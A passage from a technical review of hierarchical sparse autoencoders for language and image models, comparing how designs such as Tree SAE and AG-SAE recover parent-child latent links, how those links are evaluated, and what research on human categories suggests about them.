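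This repair depends on finding the link first. In the absorbing dictionary, the parent latent is never active with the child latent, so the link fails the co-activity test. The link also fails in the correct dictionary, because the latents contribute $c$ and $p$, which are at right angles, and the score is $1 - 2/1 = -1$, worse than having no parent. For this pair of features, the score is positive only when the child latent carries between a third and all of the parent's direction. The criterion therefore suits related features whose directions overlap, which conflicts with the ideal of an orthogonal refinement.

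Link-finding and repair can still help on real activations, where absorption is often partial and some features overlap. One round applied to a trained SAE reduced the measured share of absorption from 42.1% to 28.1%, with almost no change in reconstruction.

### A test with known parents

Since nobody knows the true hierarchy in a language model, *When Trees Are Not Enough* also tested the designs on artificial data with 24 features in 24 dimensions. Eight features had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. A child could occur only when all of its parents did. A parent set counted as correct only if the SAE had found the features involved and linked the child to exactly the right parents. The test also included 32 false links, such as links to grandparents or to only one of two parents.

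| Design | Features found (of 24) | No parent (of 8) | One parent (of 8) | Two parents (of 8) | False links rejected (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 24 | 8 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Matryoshka SAE | 19 | 8 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Tree SAE | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| HSAE | 23 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 25 |
| AG-SAE | 24 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

AG-SAE got all 24 parent sets right, while the other methods got 8 to 10. The comparison is partly unfair. The standard and Matryoshka SAEs record no links, so they were right by default about the features without parents. Tree SAE and HSAE can't represent two parents, so neither could have scored above 16. But HSAE found 23 of the features and linked only two of the eight that had a single parent, so the one-parent limit doesn't fully explain its low score. The standard SAE found every feature but no hierarchy, which shows that finding features and finding their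 relations are separate problems.

The data also suited AG-SAE. Children never occurred without all their parents, and related features had overlapping directions, as the scoring formula requires. There were as many dimensions as features, so superposition was unnecessary. The test therefore shows that AG-SAE can recover several parents when its assumptions hold.

### How common are several parents?

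On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, AG-SAE trained four dictionaries with 30,720 latents in total and allowed links between the latents. It found at least one parent for 7,091 of them. Of these, 1,670 (23.55%) had several parents. A tree allows only one parent per latent, so it would have to drop at least one link for each of the 1,670. The share with several parents was 24.82% when the researchers trained on medical abstracts instead of general text, and 32.81% on a different model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base. Although AG-SAE is designed to look for hierarchy, about 65% of the latents in the main experiment had no links at all.

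One of the latents with several parents fires on references to appellants, the people who bring an appeal in court. Its three parents fire on appellate expressions, on words such as "appeal" and "appellant", and on terms for the parties in a lawsuit. All three were active on 442 of the 484 tokens that activated the child. The child fired on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents were active, but on no more than 38% of any single parent's tokens. Removing any one parent made the match noticeably worse.

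The child is thus very nearly the overlap of its parents, as "red triangle" is the overlap of "red" and "triangle". Such a latent could be a concept that the model uses, or a composition that the SAE made to reduce the number of active latents. Requiring a child to improve the reconstruction rules out exact duplicates but doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, and both kinds of latent would count towards the 23.55%. Given that figure, a single-parent design would still distort many of the relations among an SAE's own latents. Separate tests are needed to determine whether people would recognise these links as meaningful.

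### The designs on the same model

*When Trees Are Not Enough* also trained several of the rival designs on the same Gemma activations, with similar training budgets.

| Design | Variance explained | L0 | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 66.8% | 50.0 | 51.4% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 68.0% | 50.0 | 12.7% |
| HSAE | 66.5% | 50.0 | 10.2% |
| AG-SAE | 67.0% | 50.1 | 9.2% |
| Tree SAE | 66.3% | 40.8 | 5.1% |

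All four alternatives reduced absorption to at most a quarter of the standard SAE's rate, with little change in reconstruction. The Matryoshka SAE achieved most of that improvement without recorded links. Only two of AG-SAE's 30,720 latents were dead.

Small differences in the table mean little. The Matryoshka SAE and Tree SAE each had all 30,720 latents in one dictionary, while the others split them among four dictionaries that worked separately. This may explain why the Matryoshka SAE reconstructs better than the standard SAE here but worse in Bussmann and colleagues' comparison. The researchers attribute part of Tree SAE's low absorption to its lower L0, but Chanin and colleagues found that a lower L0 usually means more absorption. The gate and the layered loss are more likely explanations.

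Absorption rates from one publication also don't hold in another. Luo and colleagues' standard SAEs scored within 0.16 of perfect on absorption, while the standard SAE in the table, on the same layer and text, absorbed more than half the time. The two groups used different kinds of SAE and may have calculated the score differently. All of these scores come from tests on the first letters of words. They show that a design can keep "starts with S" active on "short". It's reasonable to hope that a design can also keep "mammal" active on "dog", but the tests didn't cover this.

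### What the links can't express

A gate encodes implication, which suits is-a relations but not most part-whole relations. If Tree SAE placed "wheel" under "car", the "wheel" latent couldn't fire on the 30 invented photographs from earlier that show a wheel but no car. If it placed "car" under "wheel", the "car" latent couldn't fire on the 60 photographs that show a car without a visible wheel.

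H-SAE could avoid this by learning one sub-latent for wheels under "car" and another under "bicycle". But these sub-latents belong to separate sub-dictionaries, and nothing records that both detect wheels. Hinton's word-recognition network had the same drawback because it had a separate unit for the letter H at each position in a word.

Allowing a feature to have several parents doesn't solve the problem either. AG-SAE requires all of a child's parents to be active together. This works for a bat, which is both a mammal and a winged animal, but not for a wheel, which can belong to a car or a bicycle, because a photograph of a wheel seldom shows both.

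HSAE's rule comes closest to allowing for parts, since a whole could in principle match the sum of its parts. With categories, usually one child would fire at a time and match the parent alone, whereas several parts would fire at once and together make up the whole. Both patterns can satisfy the loss, and the tree links parent and child the same way in each case, so a reader couldn't tell whether a child is a kind of its parent or a part of it. The sum would also fall short of the whole whenever some parts were out of sight.

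A gate does allow some parts to be placed under their wholes. In the same photographs, "beak" could sit under "bird", next to "sparrow", without any loss in reconstruction. None of these designs labels its links by type, so the link that makes a beak part of a bird would look exactly like the link that makes a sparrow a kind of bird.

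## How to tell whether a recovered hierarchy is real

An absorption rate shows whether a general latent keeps firing, but not whether a latent's assigned parent is correct. Nobody knows the true hierarchy inside a language model, so researchers test links indirectly by checking whether two latents fire together, whether their directions fit, or whether their labels make sense as a pair. The choice of test matters, since Tree SAE comes first in one published comparison of links and last in another.

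### Where activation coverage goes wrong

The usual test is activation coverage, the share of a child latent's active inputs on which the supposed parent latent is also active. A pair counts as linked if its coverage exceeds a chosen threshold. Absorption makes this test miss true links, because an absorbed parent latent doesn't fire with its child. *Tree SAE* shows that the test also produces false links.

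Latent 1343 in a two-layer Tree SAE fires mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning". By the coverage test, it is the parent of at least three other latents. Two of them fire on more specific expressions of time, such as "Monday". The third, latent 15275, fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". Latent 1343 is only weakly active on those words, but coverage counts all activations above zero equally.

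Latent 3098 in a four-layer Tree SAE causes a different problem. It fires on about 20% of tokens, and the researchers could find no meaningful pattern in those tokens. Its decoder direction is close to the direction in which the activations vary most. Most of the rarer, interpretable latents have perfect coverage by latent 3098, so the test would make it the parent of most of them.

Frequent firing can't be the whole explanation. If latent 3098 fired independently of the others, it would cover about 20% of their inputs, not 100%. The gate in a Tree SAE may be partly responsible, since it guarantees perfect coverage for every link in the tree, sensible or not. But an unrelated pair in a Matryoshka SAE, which has no gate, also had coverage of 0.98.

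### A condition on directions

*Tree SAE* proposes a second test, the reconstruction condition, which requires both latents to help rebuild the child concept. The researchers train a linear probe to separate the tokens on which the child latent fires from all other tokens. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give an estimate $d_c^*$ of the child concept's direction. The score compares this with the decoder directions of the two latents:

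$$S = \min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\right)$$

The time latent scores high with the two time-related children and much lower with the political one. The dense latent matches the probes poorly for all ten children examined.

The direction condition can't replace coverage. One latent fires on numerical prefixes, including the token "Mon", and its direction matches the probe for "Monday" better than the time latent's does. Numerical prefixes would therefore be a better parent for "Monday" than time if direction were the only condition. The researchers require both conditions because coverage ensures that the parent is general enough.

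The result also depends on the probe. In the earlier example with perpendicular features $p$ and $c$, the child's inputs have the activation $p + c$. A probe pointing in that direction has a dot product of 0.71 with both $p$ and $c$, so the correct latents score 0.71. But some of the other inputs contain $p$ alone, and the probe that separates the child's inputs from the others by the widest margin points along $c$. Its dot product with $p$ is 0, so the test would reject a correct link. The probes in *Tree SAE* evidently keep some of the parent's direction, since sensible pairs score well, but training them differently could change the scores.

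### Seven requirements

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, list what a hierarchy of latents should satisfy. Three of their seven requirements concern what the latents mean:

- Each latent should stand for a concept that people can understand. As a rough measure, the researchers calculate how similar the images that activate it are.
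- A child should be more specific than its parent, so its images should be more alike.
- Children of the same parent should resemble one another.

The researchers checked the second measure on the class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 94% of the parent-child links, the child's images were more alike than the parent's, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The other four requirements concern activations. Let $a_p$ be the parent's activation, $a_c$ a child's, and $m$ the activation of whichever of the parent's children is strongest on an input:

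$$\begin{aligned}
\text{implication} &= P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)\\
\text{dominance} &= P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0)\\
\text{refinement} &= P(m > 0 \mid a_p > 0)\\
\text{correlation} &= \rho(a_p, m) \text{ over inputs with } m > 0
\end{aligned}$$

Implication is the same as activation coverage. Dominance measures whether the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active. Refinement measures how often an active parent comes with at least one active child. In the last formula, $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the parent and the strongest child always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

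Eight invented photographs show how the scores work:

| Photograph | "mammal" | "dog" | "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog in the distance | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| dog on a lawn | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| dog on a sofa | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| close-up of a dog | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| cat in the distance | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| close-up of a cat | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| horse | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| whale | 5 | 0 | 0 |

"Mammal" is active on three of the four photographs that activate "dog", so implication is 75% for "dog". Implication is 100% for "cat". Dominance is 2/3 for "dog", because "mammal" is weaker than "dog" on the sofa photograph, and 1/2 for "cat". "Mammal" is active on seven photographs, five of which also activate a child, so refinement is 71%.

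The correlation is −1 because, across the six photographs of dogs and cats, "mammal" gets weaker every time the child latent gets stronger. In the close-up of the dog, "mammal" doesn't fire at all, which is ordinary, or hard, absorption. In the other five, both latents are active but the parent weakens as the child grows stronger, which is soft absorption. The correlation would still be −1 without the close-up. An implication test can't detect soft absorption, so "cat" passes it perfectly.

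### When a low score isn't a fault

A low score can be accurate. Grandien and colleagues give the example of a model that may be surer that it sees an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. They therefore expect dominance and correlation to hold on average, not for every input.

Dominance may not be reliable even for that. The perfect dictionary for four words described earlier represents a dog as the "animal" vector plus an orthogonal refinement. With all directions scaled to length 1, "animal" fires at about 1.7 and the refinement at about 2.4. The refinement is the child feature, and it is always stronger than its parent, so dominance is 0% even though the dictionary has no absorption. Dominance makes sense if activations measure the strength of evidence, but they also measure how far a vector extends along a direction.

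A negative correlation between a parent and its child is also hard to interpret, because the SAE might have created it or the underlying features might really vary in opposite directions. Artificial data can separate these explanations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from a known hierarchy and can scale each child's strength with its parent's. If an SAE trained on such data showed a negative correlation, the SAE would have to be the cause.

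The requirements also allow relations other than is-a. Grandien and colleagues place "tennis racket" under "tennis" as a specific aspect of it, though a racket isn't a kind of tennis. A racket latent that always fired alongside a stronger tennis latent could satisfy every requirement, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a graph is a taxonomy.

### Building a graph from firing patterns

Most SAEs record no links between features, so Grandien and colleagues had to build them. They used a method from *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) that weights activation coverage by how strongly the child feature activates. In the invented photographs, "dog" has a total activation of 21, of which 12 falls on photographs where "mammal" is also active, so its weighted coverage is 57%. For "cat" it is 100%. Grandien and colleagues set the threshold at 90%, which would keep the link from "mammal"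 to "cat" and drop the one to "dog".

The graph thus leaves out the links that hard absorption has damaged most. Implication is high among the remaining links, but refinement falls because, without "dog", "mammal" has an active child on only two of its seven photographs.

The researchers also removed small isolated groups, direct links from grandparents to grandchildren, and latents with more than about 300 children. Those latents were often active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning, so removing them guards against parents like latent 3098.

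Wittenmayer and colleagues designed the method for image patches. They warn that whole-image activations could link "field" to "cow" just because cows tend to stand in fields. Two of the three sets of SAEs that Grandien and colleagues tested use whole images, so the graphs from those two could contain this error. Working with patches still doesn't isolate is-a relations. Wittenmayer and colleagues deliberately accept both "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" as children of "turtle".

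### Six designs on image models

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE, each with about 6,100 latents, on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B, a Google model that takes images as well as text. Among the less familiar designs, EWG-SAE gives separate groups of latents different sparsity penalties, and a Matryoshka SAE nests sparsity limits instead of dictionary widths. The table gives each graph's number of latents and deepest level, averaged over three training runs. Level 1 contains the most general latents.

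| Design | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 2,120; level 3.7 | 833; level 4.7 | 854; level 3.0 |
| EWG-SAE | 974; level 2.7 | 465; level 2.7 | 1,096; level 3.0 |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012; level 3.0 | 428; level 2.0 | 639; level 3.0 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341; level 5.7 | 1,976; level 6.3 | 2,905; level 4.7 |
| H-SAE | 6,137; level 2.0 | 6,137; level 2.0 | 6,137; level 2.0 |
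| MP-SAE | empty | empty | 245; level 1.3 |

The deepest level of a recovered hierarchy can contain very few latents. On CLIP, the TopK SAE had only 80 latents at level 3 or below, compared with 1,147 for the nested-sparsity design. The MP-SAE graphs were empty or contained only a single parent and its children, probably because matching pursuit makes similar latents less likely to fire together.

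About a third of the plain TopK SAE's latents on CLIP formed a graph, and the links scored well on specificity and sibling similarity. The SAE wasn't trained to find hierarchy, but the photographs fall into nested categories. A latent that fires on most of another's images and on many others will usually have more varied images, so selecting pairs by coverage already favours sensible links. However, the activation strengths of parents and children were inconsistent, and active parents seldom came with an active child.

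The nested-sparsity design has to reconstruct each input from its 64 strongest latents, then from 128, and so on up to all of them. When the limit is high, switching off a parent has little benefit, which probably explains why general and specific latents fire together more often here than in the other graphs without built-in links. But some of the extra depth may be repetition. On CLIP, about 1,700 of its latents overlapped heavily with a sibling (Jaccard similarity above 0.5). Specificity also rose clearly from level 1 to level 2 but hardly at all below that.

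Some groups in the recovered hierarchy make sense only if you know how CLIP learned. One "pool" latent has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learns from captions, so it can group things that look different but share a word. The group is real in that it reflects how CLIP represents these images, but swimming pools and billiard tables aren't kinds of the same thing. Another group has angels under birds, probably because of their wings.

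H-SAE's built-in links guarantee that parent and child features fire together, but the links had little meaning. The images that activated a typical child were about as varied as randomly chosen ones. The images that activated parents were somewhat more alike, so the child was more specific than its parent in almost none of the links, compared with the half expected by chance. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

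Grandien and colleagues attribute this more to poor sub-latents than to the idea of a hierarchy. Their settings may have contributed. They used 361 top-level latents with 32 active at once, so each fired on about 9% of images on average, and every active latent had to use a sub-latent even if none was suitable. The original H-SAEs had far more top-level latents and were used on text, so the result may not apply to them.

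No design eliminated soft absorption. On CLIP, every SAE with a graph had a positive average correlation between parents and children, but each also had many groups where the correlation was negative. Matryoshka training reduced hard absorption but did not prevent soft absorption. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent activations.

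### Three tests on a language model

*When Trees Are Not Enough* compares links on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. It tests each sampled link in three ways:

1. The parents' contributions must predict the child's contribution on new text, and do so better than no parents, a subset of them or alternative parents. This is the predictive test.
2. Adding the child must reconstruct the activations better than the parents do alone.
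3. A language model must judge that the link makes sense. For a single parent, it reads labels and example texts for both latents and decides whether the child's concept is a subset or a more specific version of the parent's, a criterion borrowed from Luo and colleagues.

The first three result columns below are for links with one parent. The last column is the share of all sampled links that passed every test. For AG-SAE and the standard SAE, the sample includes links with two or three parents.

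| Design | Predictive | Child adds something | Meaning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 99.75% | 97.00% | 76.88% | 69.56% |
| HSAE | 92.88% | 92.13% | 56.88% | 51.13% |
| Standard SAE, links added later | 71.50% | 75.50% | 69.13% | 40.63% |
| Matryoshka SAE, one parent each | 48.25% | 54.50% | 24.25% | 22.38% |
| Tree SAE | 24.63% | 24.13% | 23.25% | 18.75% |

The overall figures for AG-SAE and HSAE aren't quite comparable, because AG-SAE's figure covers 1,600 links, half of them with several parents, while HSAE's covers 800 links with one parent each. The separate results for two and three parents imply that 74% of AG-SAE's single-parent links passed all three tests, so its lead over HSAE is larger among single-parent links than in the overall figures.

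*Tree SAE* reports the opposite for its own design. The researchers sampled 100 parent latents from each SAE and checked whether the parent's and child's decoder directions were both among the five that best matched the child's probe. Substantially more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in TopK, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAEs, whether the researchers took the pairs from the tree or found them from activations.

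### Why the rankings disagree

The two directional tests reward different geometries. Take $p$ and $c$ again, and compare the correct latents with a softly absorbing pair in which the child latent carries half of the parent's direction:

| Measure | Correct latents | Softly absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength without the child | 1 | 1 |
| Parent's strength with the child | 1 | 0.5 |
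| Activation coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Reconstruction score, with $d_c^*$ along $p + c$ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Predictive score | 0 | 0.20 |

The predictive score is the share of the child's contribution that the parent's contribution can account for. Like the score AG-SAE uses to choose parents, it is higher for pairs with overlapping directions, so the correct link fails and the softly absorbing pair passes. The reconstruction condition gives both pairs the same score because it compares each latent with the whole child concept rather than with the other latent.

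In one Tree SAE on GPT-2 Small, the decoder directions of parents and children with perfect coverage had an average absolute cosine of 0.044. A single parent's predictive score can't exceed the square of that cosine, about 0.002, and it must beat every competitor's score by at least 0.001 to pass the test. A typical link would barely pass even if the two latents' strengths were perfectly proportional.

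Each group's test also resembles its training objective. The Tree SAE researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their layered loss pushes a parent's direction towards its child's concept, and the reconstruction condition measures that alignment. AG-SAE trains its dictionary to strengthen the same match between parents and child that the predictive test measures. It scored 99.75% on that test with new text, so the result isn't circular, but it mainly confirms that the training worked.

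The models and samples also differ. *Tree SAE* used layer 5 of GPT-2 Small and chose parent latents from the half that fire most often. The AG-SAE researchers built their own version of Tree SAE for a larger model. *Tree SAE* notes that Gemma-2-2B can benefit from different training settings.

The meaning test doesn't use this geometry directly, but Tree SAE also scored lowest on that test, at 23.25%. This may be because training reassigns inactive children without checking whether the concepts are related. A reassigned latent then learns whatever reduces the error on its new parent's inputs, which could be how a latent for political parties ends up under one for time.

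The number of dictionaries may matter more. The designs with four separate dictionaries (AG-SAE, HSAE and the standard SAE) scored above 56% on meaning for single-parent links, while the two with a single dictionary scored below 25%. In separate dictionaries, a "dog" latent has to represent the whole vector for a dog, including what makes it a mammal, so it overlaps with a "mammal" latent in another dictionary and probably gets a similar label. In a single dictionary, the "dog" latent only has to add what the "mammal" latent leaves out, which may be hard to label even when the link is correct.

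## What research on human categories suggests

An implication test counts an error whenever a child latent fires without its parent. This is appropriate only if the model treats "a penguin is a bird" as a rule without exceptions. Experiments have shown that people's categories are looser than that, although psychologists once assumed that human memory holds such rules. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their categories may be looser too. Experiments on people can't establish whether they are, but they suggest which latents to expect and which missing activations shouldn't count as errors.

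### A tree in memory

In 1969, Collins and Quillian proposed that people store concepts in a tree, where "canary" links to "bird" and "bird" links to "animal". Canaries inherit facts from both, so memory needs to store "breathes" only under "animal". To confirm that a canary breathes, a person follows the links upward, so judgments should take longer when two concepts are further apart in the tree. Psychologists call this the distance effect.

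Collins and Quillian found this effect in reaction times, but *Semantic Memory Redux*, by Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, reports that later studies often didn't. Reaction times also depend on how typical something is of its category. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is. Both are one link below "bird", so the simple tree predicts no difference.

Rosch and Mervis explained typicality by shared attributes. A category's typical members share many attributes with its other members and few with members of rival categories. Penguins are atypical birds by both measures. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* points out that they don't fly, sing or nest in trees, and that they swim expertly with wings that look like fins.

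A rival theory from the 1970s replaced the tree with lists of features. In this theory, a person decides whether an Airedale is an animal by checking whether the features of animals are among the known features of Airedales. The hierarchy is then only implicit in the overlap between the lists, much as it is in a flat dictionary.

Familiar words are a poor test of these theories, because people may have memorised some facts directly, such as that whales are mammals. Murphy and colleagues therefore taught people new hierarchies in four experiments. In the first, the hierarchy was implicit in the properties of coloured shapes. In the next two, people learned nested categories of invented bugs and a tree of new categories. None of these three experiments produced the results the tree theory predicts. The distance effect appeared only in the fourth, where people memorised pairs of category names.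 The researchers conclude that people can store a hierarchy and reason from it, but find this difficult and avoid it when they can.

People reason from categories when they have nothing else to go on. If a friend's new dog is a "muffelet", you can infer that it has four legs and probably barks. When people categorize familiar things, both memory and comparison seem to matter. *Associative and Similarity-based Processes in Categorization Decisions* found that reaction times depend separately on typicality and on how readily people name the item as a member of the category.

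If a language model works similarly, it could answer correctly that robins are animals without representing "animal" each time it reads "robin". The absence of an "animal" activation would then accurately reflect what the model represents. To detect the relation, a researcher would need inputs that require it, such as a question about what robins have in common with fish.

### The level people name first

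In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) asked 200 students to list the attributes of 90 kinds of object at three levels of generality, such as "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair". They kept attributes that at least six of 20 students had listed, and seven other people then corrected the lists. The table gives the average number of attributes at each level.

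| Taxonomy | General (e.g. "furniture") | Middle (e.g. "chair") | Specific (e.g. "kitchen chair") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Tools | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Vehicles | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Birds | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

For furniture, almost all the attributes appear at the middle level, so "chair" is at the basic level, the most general level at which the members of a category have many attributes in common. The researchers had expected "sparrow" and "eagle" to be basic too, but the students already listed 14 attributes for "bird", which makes "bird" the basic level.

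People also prefer basic-level names. In another experiment, students named pictures of these objects. Some students saw only one picture from each general category, so "furniture" would have been enough to identify a chair. Across all versions of the experiment, 1,595 of the 1,618 names were at the basic level and only one was more general. Other students from the same population made no errors with the general names and few with the specific ones, so not knowing the other names doesn't explain the preference.

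The basic level can change with experience. One participant, a former airplane mechanic, listed many attributes that distinguished types of airplane, whereas most students treated "airplane" as basic. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) likewise describe experts and novices as differing in their knowledge of specific categories. The classifier of aircraft families described earlier had separate latents for the landing gear of a Boeing 737 and a Dash 8, so its distinctions were closer to the mechanic's than to the students'. A list of basic-level words from psychology would therefore be a poor guide to which latents every model should have.

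### Calculating the best level

Two early explanations of why basic, or middle-level, categories are special favour other levels instead. The first was that basic categories are the easiest to infer from a feature, but this measure always favours the most general category, since "has wings" implies "animal" at least as strongly as it implies "bird". The second was that basic categories best predict their members' features, but this generally favours the most specific category, since a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general.

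Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, combine the two considerations. Imagine guessing whether an object has a feature $f$, and guessing "yes" as often as the feature occurs. The chance that the object has the feature and you guess so is $P(f)^2$. If you know that the object belongs to category $c$, the chance becomes $P(f \mid c)^2$. Category utility adds up the improvement over all features and multiplies it by how common the category is:

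$$CU(c) = P(c) \sum_f \left[ P(f \mid c)^2 - P(f)^2 \right]$$

A small example is a world that contains a poodle, a beagle, a robin, a sparrow and a stone, all equally common. Each number in the first five rows is the share of a group that has the feature.

| | Everything | Animals | Dogs | Poodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breathes | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| fur, barks, wags its tail (each) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
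| feathers, wings, beak (each) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| curly coat | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| red breast | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of improvements | – | 0.945 | 2.57 | 3.32 |
| Share of everything, $P(c)$ | – | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Category utility** | – | 0.76 | **1.03** | 0.66 |

"Dog" and "bird" tie for the highest utility. "Poodle" predicts features best but applies to few things, and "animal" predicts little even though it applies to most things.

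The formula also has a simple connection to reconstruction error. Suppose a dictionary has one latent per category, only one latent fires on each object, and it returns the average feature list of its category. If the categories cover everything without overlapping, their utilities add up to the reduction in mean squared error compared with using a single average for everything. In the example, that single average has an error of 1.92:

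| Latents | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| animal, stone | 1.50 |
| dog, bird, stone | 0.20 |
| poodle, beagle, robin, sparrow, stone | 0 |

Replacing "animal" with "dog" and "bird" adds one latent and reduces the error by 1.30. The next two latents together reduce it by only 0.20. A small dictionary should therefore learn the basic level before the specific one, and the reconstruction loss alone does little to favor keeping "animal". The first group of latents in a Matryoshka SAE might then contain "dog" and "bird" rather than the top of the taxonomy.

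That prediction assumes that activations, like people's attribute lists, have a jump in shared features at the middle level, which may not be true. In Nava and Wyart's word counts, the association between words fell smoothly, on average, as their distance in WordNet grew. An average over many branches could hide a jump, though. Comparing how much each level of a taxonomy reduces the error in a model's own activations would test for one.

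Corter and Gluck tested the formula on Rosch and colleagues' attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. When they calculated the base rates within each general category, the basic level had the highest utility for all nine basic categories. But "fruit" then covers everything under consideration, so its utility is zero by definition. When they added an invented contrasting category with no shared features, the basic level scored highest for only five of the nine, and "fruit" scored higher than "apple", "peach" and "grapes". When the contrasting category shared two of fruit's features, "apple" and "peach" again scored higher than "fruit".

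The same thing happens in the small example. With four stones instead of one, the utility of "animal" rises to 0.98 and that of "dog" falls to 0.90. So the best level depends on what else is in the set. An "animal" latent is less useful in a dictionary trained on text about pets than in one trained on text about everything.

### Why parts appear in the middle

Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, examined the kinds of attributes people list. They counted an attribute as a part if it fitted a sentence such as "a saw has a handle", and they also counted materials as parts, such as the wood of a guitar. In Rosch and colleagues' corrected lists for objects, parts made up 20% of the attributes at the general level, 64% at the basic level and 60% at the specific level. In uncorrected lists for plants and animals, the figures were 25%, 70% and 46%.

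Parts also distinguish basic categories from one another. Among the 20 kinds of vehicle studied, a typical part belonged to three, while a typical attribute that was not a part belonged to six. Tversky and Hemenway suggest that parts matter so much because they connect appearance with function. For example, a chair's seat is a flat surface at a certain height and is also the part you sit on.

This connects part-of relations to is-a relations. A chair differs from other furniture largely in having a seat, a back and legs. If a model represents "chair" as "furniture" plus a refinement, the refinement may consist mostly of such attributes. A latent that fires on seats and backs could then represent those parts, or it could be the model's main evidence for "chair". People also describe parts in more detail below the basic level. When they listed parts of specific plants and animals, 34% of the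 parts had a modifier, as in "red petals", compared with 10% at the basic level. Narrow latents might likewise represent features of a part rather than whole subcategories.

The uncorrected lists also contain a human counterpart to absorption. People listed fewer parts for "desk lamp" than for "lamp", although they accepted that a desk lamp has the same parts. Tversky and Hemenway suggest that people list the parts that are informative. "Trunk" distinguishes a tree from grass but not a pine from an oak, so people leave it out when describing a pine. A sparsity penalty has a similar effect on a parent latent. In both cases, an omission is weak evidence that the information is missing. A direct question is a better test for people, as a linear probe is for a network.

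### Car seats, stereos and lambs

*A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories* (Hampton, 1982) found that people often violate the transitivity expected of is-a relations. They accept that A is a B and that B is a C, but deny that A is a C. Twenty students judged whether objects were chairs, beds, lamps, shelves or cases, whether each of those categories was furniture, and whether the objects were furniture. All 20 accepted that a chair is furniture, but ten said that a car seat is a chair and not furniture, while eight said it is both. Of the 18 who counted lamps as furniture, 15 said that a car headlight is a lamp but not furniture.

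Overall, 22% of the judgments broke the chain in this way, and 21% did in a second experiment with other categories. These figures show that people tolerate such cases, but not how common they are in ordinary life, because Hampton chose the objects to produce them. Seventeen students in the second experiment accepted that birds are pets, and all 17 said that a vulture is a bird but not a pet. When asked about the general statements again, the students were no less confident.

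One objection is that the words are ambiguous, and a headlight is a "lamp" in a different sense from the lamps that furnish a room. If so, students who kept to one sense should have said that a headlight is neither a lamp nor furniture. Hampton checked the 44 objects on which opinion was most divided. Among the responses that were consistent with the hierarchy, 230 rejected both categories and 232 accepted both. Ambiguity can therefore explain only about half of these cases.

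Hampton's own explanation is that people judge by similarity. Suppose a car seat has a back and is for sitting on. A chair has both attributes, and it also has legs and is found in homes. Furniture has legs and is found in homes. If each attribute is a direction at right angles to the others, the cosines are

$$\cos(\text{car seat}, \text{chair}) = \cos(\text{chair}, \text{furniture}) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{4}} \approx 0.71, \qquad \cos(\text{car seat}, \text{furniture}) = 0$$

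With a cut-off of 0.5, a car seat is a chair and a chair is furniture, but a car seat isn't furniture.

People also often fail to pass properties down a hierarchy. Sloman (1998), in *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree*, asked people to judge arguments such as "all electronic equipment has parts made of germanium, therefore all stereos have parts made of germanium". In five experiments, they often didn't treat such arguments as certain, even when they agreed that stereos are electronic equipment. They tended to judge an argument as stronger when the two categories were more similar.

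*Thinking intuitively* (Hampton, 2012) describes a related fallacy. People judged whether "all lambs are friendly" or "all dirty German lambs are friendly" was more likely to be true. The second must be true if the first is, so the first can't be more likely. Yet 46% chose the first, while half called the two equally likely and 4% chose the second.

These errors matter for dictionaries that enforce a tree. Suppose Tree SAE put "car seat" under "chair" and "chair" under "furniture". The gates would switch off the "car seat" latent whenever "furniture" was inactive, including on most descriptions of cars. If the model has learned the looser human categories, the design would impose a rule that the model doesn't follow. The strict rule may be right for formal categories, such as the species in a biology textbook or the offences in a legal code. Each chain therefore needs its own test, because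 even if both of these links are correct, "car seat" may not belong under "furniture".

### Graded membership

People disagree mostly about items at the edges of categories. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had 30 students make 540 judgments of membership in each of two sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about intermediate cases, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions.

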